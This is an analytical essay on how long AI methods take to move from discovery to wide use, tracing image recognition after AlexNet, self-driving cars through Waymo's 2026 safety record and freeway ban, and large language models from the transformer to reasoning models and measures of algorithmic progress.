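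About six months later, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the main contest in image recognition. It used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had released in 2009. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer on 15.3 percent of the test images, while the runner-up missed it on 26.2 percent. The 2011 winner had missed it on 25.8 percent, so the older methods had made no progress in a year.

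Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old.

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Small detectors that scan the image | 1980, trained with backpropagation by 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Famous from 1986 |
| Extra training images made by altering the originals | In use for the cheque reader by 1998 |
| Units that output zero for any negative total, which speeds up training | Revived around 2010 |
| Switching off random units during training, so that the network does not depend on a few of them | Hinton's group, 2012 |
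| About 1.2 million labelled photographs | ImageNet, 2009, and its contest from 2010 |
| Cheap graphics processors | Easy to program for general calculation from about 2007 |

The biggest change was scale. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the network in the cheque reader. Training it took five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games. These chips do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a network consists mostly of such arithmetic.

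AlexNet was trained on only about two and a half times as many images as the 500,000 pictures of characters that LeCun's group had used. But its images were far larger, and they showed a thousand kinds of everyday object instead of 95 letters, digits and other symbols. Researchers could therefore test whether a method that read digits could also recognise a wide range of objects.

The methods were developed enough by 2012 that another team might have won that year's ImageNet competition. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that the result should to some extent have come from his own laboratory, which had done more than any other to develop the techniques. He blamed his students' graduation dates and other commitments, and Hinton agreed that LeCun had been unlucky. The 2012 result therefore looks more like data and computing power catching up with a known method than a sudden discovery.

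### Speech and photographs

Neural networks changed speech recognition before the contest. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying them to speech. Within months, according to a book that Haigh quotes, their system matched one the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. The networks replaced the part that matched sounds, but much of the older statistical system around it stayed in place.

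Photo search came next. In May 2013, about seven months after the contest results, Google let people search their own unlabelled pictures for things like "beach", using a system its engineers had based on the Toronto design. Google had already bought the small company founded by Hinton and his two students, and Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to lead a new laboratory. The best program in the contest included the right answer among its guesses for about 72 percent of the images in 2010 and about 97 percent in 2017, the contest's last year.

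As with neural translation, these launches were quick because Google could add the new method to services people already used. Progress had been slow earlier, when the method lacked data, computing power and supporters.

### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

If a lack of data was holding back progress, a forecaster might do better to watch for new datasets than for new algorithms. The scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross made this argument in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He looked at six of the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years and calculated how old the key algorithm and dataset were when each advance occurred.

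| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

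He concluded that datasets might be what had held AI back. The algorithms were often already in the literature, waiting for the right data.

The sample is too small and too selective to establish this. Wissner-Gross gives no rule for deciding which advances were the most publicised, and every case is a success. Testing whether a new dataset predicts a breakthrough would also require datasets that led nowhere. A study reported in VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware* chose its cases better, tracing 113 families of algorithms that textbooks had singled out as important, whether or not they had improved much. But it measured speed on general computing problems, so its results don't settle the question about AI.

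The averages also depend on which version of each algorithm and dataset Wissner-Gross dated. He usually dates an algorithm from an early ancestor but a dataset from a recent version. He treats GoogLeNet as a "variant" of a 25-year-old method, but counts Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before. Suppose instead that GoogLeNet's algorithm dates from AlexNet in 2012, the Atari program's from DeepMind's first version in 2013, and Watson's data from the launch of Wikipedia in 2001. The average age of the algorithms then falls to 10.8 years, and that of the datasets rises to 4.2. Changing these three dates out of twelve reduces the gap from more than 15 years to less than seven.

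Some of the cases are doubtful. He credits a 1994 system with human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but dictation software was only becoming usable at the end of that decade. Deep Blue relied heavily on special chips that examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so a collection of grandmaster games was hardly its main ingredient. The table has no column for computing power, although AlexNet would have been impractical without graphics processors.

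A short lag between a dataset and a result doesn't show that data was the bottleneck, either. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the result, presumably because its engineers already expected the method to work. In such cases the dataset is the last step of a project already under way for other reasons. Neural translation is a counterexample from outside the sample. The matched texts had been accumulating for years before the 2014 papers, and the new network designs came last.

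The weaker claim, that researchers give algorithms too much credit and data too little, has better support. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros gives the example of face detection around 2001. Three quite different algorithms performed about equally well, and he attributes the breakthrough to training on pictures without faces as well as pictures with faces.

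Wissner-Gross also suggested that, with the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised examinations within a few years. Language models later passed many such examinations, but they used a network design from 2017 and far more computing power. The 3-year and 18-year figures are therefore best treated as a description of six famous cases.

### Counting from 1958 or 1986

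Either the perceptron or backpropagation is a reasonable starting point for the four dates. The perceptron introduced learning by adjusting weights, and backpropagation made this learning work in the kind of network people eventually used.

| Milestone | Year | Years since the perceptron (1958) | Years since backpropagation (1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstration (handwritten digits) | 1989 | 31 | 3 |
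| First sustained use (cheque reading) | 1996 | 38 | 10 |
| Wide use (speech and photographs) | About 2015 | 57 | 29 |

The date for wide use is an estimate. By 2015 neural networks were recognising speech on Android phones and sorting photographs for Google and Facebook, whose services reached well over a quarter of the people online. Most users probably didn't know they were using a neural network.

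Banks had relied on neural networks for sixteen years before the 2012 contest convinced most computer vision researchers that the method worked well. This order of events is easy to miss in the table, which covers handwriting up to 1996 and other tasks after that. Someone who surveyed the field in 2005 would have found a mature product for reading cheques and a small group of researchers who struggled to get their papers accepted. Neither finding would have shown how general the method was, because nobody had yet trained a large enough network on a varied enough set of images.

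## Self-driving cars, 1986 to 2026

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. People use the term for anything from lane-keeping on a motorway to a taxi with nobody in the front seat, which is much harder. Banks could rely on neural networks to read cheques in 1996 because the machine passed doubtful cheques to a clerk. A car at 60 miles an hour doesn't have time to wait for a person to decide, so it has to be far more reliable before anyone can use it unsupervised.

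### Twenty years of demonstrations

In an essay written around 1969, John McCarthy proposed a car that would drive itself using a television camera and a computer. Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the German military's university in Munich, made the idea work on real roads. In 1986 he fitted cameras and computers to a five-tonne Mercedes van, and the next year it drove along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. Computers were too slow to analyse whole images, so his program predicted where the lane markings would appear next and examined only those parts.

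The American Strategic Computing Initiative's test vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was much slower. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of empty road at walking pace, and DARPA gave up on it at the end of 1987. But DARPA had also funded work at Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, which Haigh considers an important foundation for later projects in his Communications of the ACM article.

In July 1995 two Navlab researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, took a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Their program steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, while the two men worked the accelerator and brake. Later that year one of Dickmanns's cars, which controlled its speed as well as its steering, went more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Denmark and back. It exceeded 175 kilometres an hour and drove itself about 95 percent of the way, but a person had to step in every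 9 kilometres on average.

DARPA returned to the problem with three contests for vehicles with nobody on board.

| Contest | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 vehicles finished, and the best covered just over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished, and Stanford won in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with other traffic | 6 of 11 finished, and Carnegie Mellon won |

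Stanford's car used lasers to find smooth ground nearby, learned what that ground looked like, and used a camera to look for more of it further ahead. This let it drive faster than the range of its lasers alone would have allowed. Google hired leading members of both winning teams and started its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

### What 98 percent leaves out

The 1995 figure of 98 percent measures distance, but safety depends on how often a car fails. If Pomerleau and Jochem drove half a mile each time they took over, the 52 miles they drove would represent 104 takeovers, or one every 27 miles. By comparison, American drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock.

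Most takeovers did not prevent a crash, but if only one in a hundred did, the minivan would have crashed once every 2,700 miles without its human supervisors, nearly 200 times as often as an ordinary driver.

Savings don't grow gradually as cars drive more of the distance themselves, because a taxi company that needs a person for 2 percent of the distance still has to pay that person for the whole journey. The last 2 percent includes many different problems, such as roadworks, flooded streets and police officers directing traffic, each so rare that solving it hardly changes the percentage.

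### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Traffic deaths are so rare that even a dangerous car could drive a long way without one. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To have 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is below F, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, because otherwise a fleet as dangerous as F could too easily have been lucky. Therefore:

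(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation n ≈ 3/F works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a very small F the natural logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

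One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent requires data on about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96. At the human fatality rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take RAND's hypothetical fleet 400 years.

Driverless Future, a website about the industry, argues that this benchmark should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Its figures show about 9 percent more deaths than fatal crashes, so the correction would raise 275 million miles to about 300 million. The choice of year matters about as much, since using the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would lower the original 275 million to 250 million.

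Injuries are far more common than deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles. A company can therefore show fairly early that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers, but it can hardly show that they kill fewer until it runs a large service.

### What companies promised

These difficulties did not stop executives from naming dates.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
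|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | A trial group near Phoenix was riding with safety drivers |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance only |
| 2016 | Ford | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | None in service |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
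| 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | General Motors postponed it |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | A few hundred cars |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million cars with full self-driving | 2020 | A few customers were testing software that they had to supervise |

Journalists were just as confident. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a prediction from a 2015 *Guardian* headline that readers would always ride in the back seat from 2020, and a *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by the same year.

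A broader list of forecasts looks no better than the famous failures, which could be a biased sample. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has followed twenty forecasts by major executives from 2017, eighteen of which were due by the end of 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the eighteen has come true, either on time or late. Brooks defines self-driving strictly, but forecasts of millions of cars would still be wrong under a looser definition.

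### How the service began

Waymo opened the first lasting driverless ride service to the public in October 2020, in part of suburban Phoenix. It had made its task much easier than the one most forecasts implied. Its cars carried lasers, radar and cameras that few private buyers would have paid for, they stayed on streets the company had mapped in detail, and Phoenix has wide roads and little rain.

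Uber and Cruise, two of the best-funded rivals in self-driving cars, gave up. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the employee behind the wheel did not brake in time. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise was not fully open with regulators about the dragging and lost its California permit. General Motors shut down the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

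In China, Baidu began charging for rides without a driver or supervisor in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and Pony.ai and WeRide run similar services. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about what Waymo had reported six months earlier.

Waymo's own announcements show rapid growth up to the spring of 2026.

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
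| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | About 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

The first and last figures come from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, the second from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the third from Claims Journal (2026). Weekly rides doubled about every five months in the first eleven months, but the next doubling took eleven months. In December, Waymo's latest public figure was still "more than 500,000", according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

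California requires operators to file more detailed numbers, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the peak in April. Between the second and third quarters, the distance its cars covered rose 18 percent while rides fell 3 percent. In the third quarter, the cars had no passenger for 48 percent of their miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars to serve new areas.

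Reports also differ on how many operating areas Waymo has. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported 13, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reported 15. Waymo had about ten in March.

### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

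| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo also gives the last reduction as 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Its staff have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires Waymo to file. But Waymo chose the benchmark, which involves judgment. For example, people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

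The human benchmark also explains much of the variation between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Los Angeles (2.49). Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's data cover only urban roads the company has already mapped.

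Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion, though it is more limited. An analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Waymo's filings with the California regulator list 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That count includes even the slightest contact, so it can't be compared with police figures for human drivers.

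Raw crash counts are much less useful. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, noted that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California that year. Waymo runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the state, so we would expect roughly this share even if its cars were safer than its competitors'.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is very close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't pass RAND's test, because people died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of blame. Waymo has also changed its software many times since 2020, so the early miles are weaker evidence about its current cars. There is strong evidence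 that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but the claim that they also kill fewer is promising but unproven.

The company's comparison excludes freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

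CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already suspended freeway rides once that year, in May, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars drove into flooded streets, and it had recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. A figure like 98 percent does not show these rare situations, some of which still cause problems after more than 200 million miles.

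### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, near the height of the optimism, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. For most events, he predicted that they would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's prediction | Not before | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Waymo runs a less restricted service, but Brooks doesn't count it as driverless |
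| Such a service in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 areas |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027 | None has |

Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at different speeds, and that forecasters go wrong by assuming a fast pace in one means a fast pace in the others. Driverless taxis are a good example because much of the work happens outside the car. Waymo employs people in control centres to advise cars that get stuck, and pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. An ordinary taxi driver does all this as part of the job, so paying for this help reduces the savings from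 removing the driver. Brooks therefore expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

A company with enough staff to help its cars on an average day can also run short when many cars meet the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. So many asked at once that staff fell behind, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

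On an average day, though, the cars need less help than Brooks believes. He writes that remote staff are thought to step in every few miles. In Hubbard's figures, the cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles. This count may omit quick confirmations that don't require a stop, but the gap is very large. The rate per mile did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026.

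Brooks's scorecard also makes his forecasting look a little better than it was. A prediction that something will not happen before a certain year can fail only if it happens early, so a cautious forecaster can be right often. His riskiest taxi prediction was the one for 2032, and from a passenger's point of view the service arrived eight years early. Brooks concedes that the service "looks and feels like this" but discounts it because people help remotely. That is a fair objection to calling the cars fully autonomous, but it matters less to someone forecasting when people would be able to ride in a taxi with no driver.

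The reply to Brooks is that self-driving cars can spread quickly once they are reliable enough, because a company can copy the same software into every car and apply much of what it learns in one city to the next. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in 22 months. Brooks himself calls the 38 percent yearly growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket launches very high for a complex technology, and Waymo's rides in California grew faster than that even when their growth slowed recently. He also thought in January that Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities in 2026, and it passed that number.

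But self-driving cars don't become reliable in all conditions at once. Waymo's cars were reliable on dry city streets years before they could be trusted near roadworks on a freeway, and its main cities get little or no snow. Each new kind of road or weather may cause another delay, which favours Brooks. New forecasts make little allowance for such delays. Land Line reports that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to add 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

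### The four dates

| Idea published | Convincing demonstration | First sustained use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | 1995 | 2020 | Not yet |

The lag from demonstration to use is 25 years, but the choice of demonstration is debatable. The lag is 33 years from Dickmanns's van on the empty autobahn in 1987, and only 13 from DARPA's 2007 contest, the first of these demonstrations in which empty cars dealt with other traffic. The 2007 contest came closest to what a taxi service needs, so the shorter lag is probably the better guide for a technology that has already worked without supervision in a demonstration.

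Driverless cars are a long way from wide use if that means a large share of all driving. Waymo had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, so it added about 175 million in the following year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, roughly 19,000 times as many as Waymo added. To account for a quarter of those miles, Waymo and its competitors would have to drive about 4,700 times as far as Waymo did that year. If total driverless mileage grew 2.8-fold a year, as Waymo's cumulative total did, reaching that level would take about eight years. At 50 percent a year, the recent growth rate of rides in California, it would take 21.

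## Large language models, 2017 to 2026

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that learns from enormous amounts of text by predicting missing or upcoming words. Google was using the network design behind today's models in its search engine two years after the design was published, whereas Waymo opened its driverless taxi service more than thirty years after Dickmanns's van drove itself along an autobahn. The history of large language models is a good test of whether discovery and implementation alternate, because the same few companies have done both since 2017.

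### From the transformer to agents

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time, whereas the transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, using attention to relate them to one another. This design suits graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel, so researchers could train much larger networks on much more text.

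In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer trained to fill in words hidden from sentences. A year later Google began using it in its search engine. BERT helped most with small words that change the meaning of a query. When someone asked whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needed a visa, the old system returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws in January 2020. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent (1 − 10^−0.05), provided the model and its training text grow as well. In May OpenAI released a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after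 seeing a few examples.

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In early 2022 OpenAI dealt with this by training the model on human feedback. People ranked several outputs, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusted the language model to produce outputs that people would rank higher.

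On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web page for chatting with a model of this kind. The model's main methods were already known, but people no longer needed technical skill to use such a model.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. To train them, developers give the models many mathematics and programming problems and use software to check the final answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

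In 2025 and 2026 companies turned these models into agents. In an agent, the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a program, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Programmers were the first large group to hand over whole tasks to agents.

### Sutskever's three periods

Kai-Fu Lee thought in 2018 that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Ilya Sutskever divides the same years differently. He co-created AlexNet, later became OpenAI's chief scientist, and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

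The year 2018 therefore falls under implementation in Lee's scheme and research in Sutskever's. Later events fit Sutskever's scheme better. When Lee told an audience in October 2018 not to expect many more discoveries, the transformer had been published sixteen months earlier, and Google published BERT at about the same time as his talk. Lee did name language understanding as a possible but unlikely source of another breakthrough.

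In Sutskever's account, scaling laws and GPT-3 gave companies a low-risk way to invest, because they could count on more chips and data to produce a better model, while hiring researchers might produce nothing. Companies all took the same approach, and he thinks the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

He gave two main reasons why this had to end. The first is that pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, needs ever more text, and the supply is finite. This worry has some independent support. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if they carried on as before.

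His second reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, which would explain why a model can get excellent test scores but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

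Sutskever thinks reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows straight away that something went wrong. Sutskever expects researchers to give models a similar running estimate of how well they are doing, called a value function, but he said this would only make learning more efficient. He declined to describe his own ideas for better generalisation.

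He also said firms were reportedly using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but his source was what people say on Twitter. Like Lee, he has a financial interest in his thesis being right. SSI has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals can spend, so its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than scale.

### New methods in the scaling years

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers found several important new methods for language models alone, which is more than we would expect if the period had been purely an age of scaling.

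| Method | Year | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model to write out its steps | 2022 | Large models solved many word problems they had previously got wrong |
| A new balance between parameters and training text | 2022 | A smaller model could beat a larger one with about the same computing power |
| Human feedback for following instructions | 2022 | Models answered requests instead of just continuing the text |
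| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 2024 | Models got better at long chains of reasoning, and better still with more time to think |

OpenAI's tests of human feedback show how much a training method can matter compared with a model's size. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters.

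Not all of these are discoveries in the strict sense. The new balance between parameters and text is better engineering of a known method. Training on human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning have a stronger claim to being discoveries, although both have older roots. OpenAI and DeepMind had used human preferences to train simulated robots in 2017, and reinforcement learning is decades old. But the transformer was also built on an existing idea, attention, which was three years old when Google used it, and most of AlexNet's ingredients had been around even longer when it was built. A rule strict enough to exclude the methods of 2022 and 2024 would also exclude much of the work from Sutskever's age of research.

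Sutskever says the field moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning. That describes 2025 fairly well, when companies were spending heavily on a method that had already worked, but not 2024, when researchers first had to make it work. In the interview he conceded that the line between scaling and finding a better use for computing power becomes "a little bit ambiguous".

Sutskever's periods fit even less well outside language. Image generators based on diffusion, a method that learns to turn random noise into a picture, improved quickly after a 2020 paper, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes that same year. The periods are best read as describing where the largest language model companies spent their money.

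### Computing power or better algorithms

A different test compares how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs with how much came from better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates both from more than 200 published test results between 2012 and 2023. It finds that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every eight to nine months on average. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 23 over three years (2^(36/9) to 2^(36/8)).

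Even so, the paper attributes most of the recent improvement to larger models and datasets. This supports Sutskever's label for 2020 to 2023. Researchers kept finding better methods, but companies increased their spending on training even faster.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much different innovations contributed to the savings by comparing transformers with LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, and by testing smaller improvements. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured efficiency gain at the level of computing power used in 2023, and most of the rest comes from the new balance between parameters and training text. A few of the smaller improvements roughly doubled efficiency, but most made less than a 1.5-fold difference.

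The 72 percent is a share of the logarithm of the gain, because the individual savings multiply together. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, the transformer would account for about 145-fold (1,000^0.72) and everything else combined for about 7-fold (1,000^0.28).

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The 2020 scaling laws had led developers to use most of any extra computing power to add parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should instead grow at the same rate.

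| DeepMind model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, did better on nearly every test.

The two studies of algorithmic progress seem to conflict. If the compute required halves every eight or nine months, it falls by a factor of between 26,000 and 92,000 over eleven years. But in the smallest experiments in the 2025 paper, all the innovations together reduced compute only about eightfold. The paper's explanation is that some innovations save more as models grow.

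Suppose the loss of an old design falls in proportion to C^−0.04 and that of a new design in proportion to C^−0.05. To match a new-design model that used computing power C, the old design needs an amount C_old such that:

C_old^−0.04 = C^−0.05

C_old = C^1.25

With these invented exponents, the new design therefore saves a factor of C^0.25. The same design saves a factor of 10 when C is 10,000 units of computing power and a factor of 100 when C is 100 million.

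It is hard to divide the credit between discovery and scaling, because much of the transformer's value appeared only when companies trained very large ones, and the same spending on older networks would have achieved far less. The transformer was invented in 2017, but much of its benefit came after 2020, so a timeline based on benefits would date the discovery too late.

In the interview, Sutskever argued that showing that a new idea works does not require the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and asked how SSI would recognise the next one. Sutskever agreed about the history but said SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others. The 2025 experiments favour Patel. In the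 smallest, the transformers used about as many calculations as one modern AI chip can do in a second or two, and nobody could have predicted from the result how large the advantage would become.

On the other hand, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new designs than on small refinements, which is close to Sutskever's view. Both studies cover only pre-training and end their comparisons in 2023, so they exclude human feedback and reasoning models.

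### Whether progress slowed after 2025

If gains from scaling had faded, measured progress should have slowed around the time of the interview. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient check because it combines many tests into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The score for GPT-6 Astra below is from Epoch's separate page on the model.

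| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro a week before the interview appeared. The scores rose 14.7 points a year up to that model and 16.4 points a year from it to GPT-6 Astra. The difference is too small to mean much, since Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone spans about seven points. But there is no sign of a slowdown.

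Epoch AI estimates that the index's growth rate had already risen by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when companies began to emphasise reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of reasoning models, so the biggest change of pace in the "age of scaling" came from a new method.

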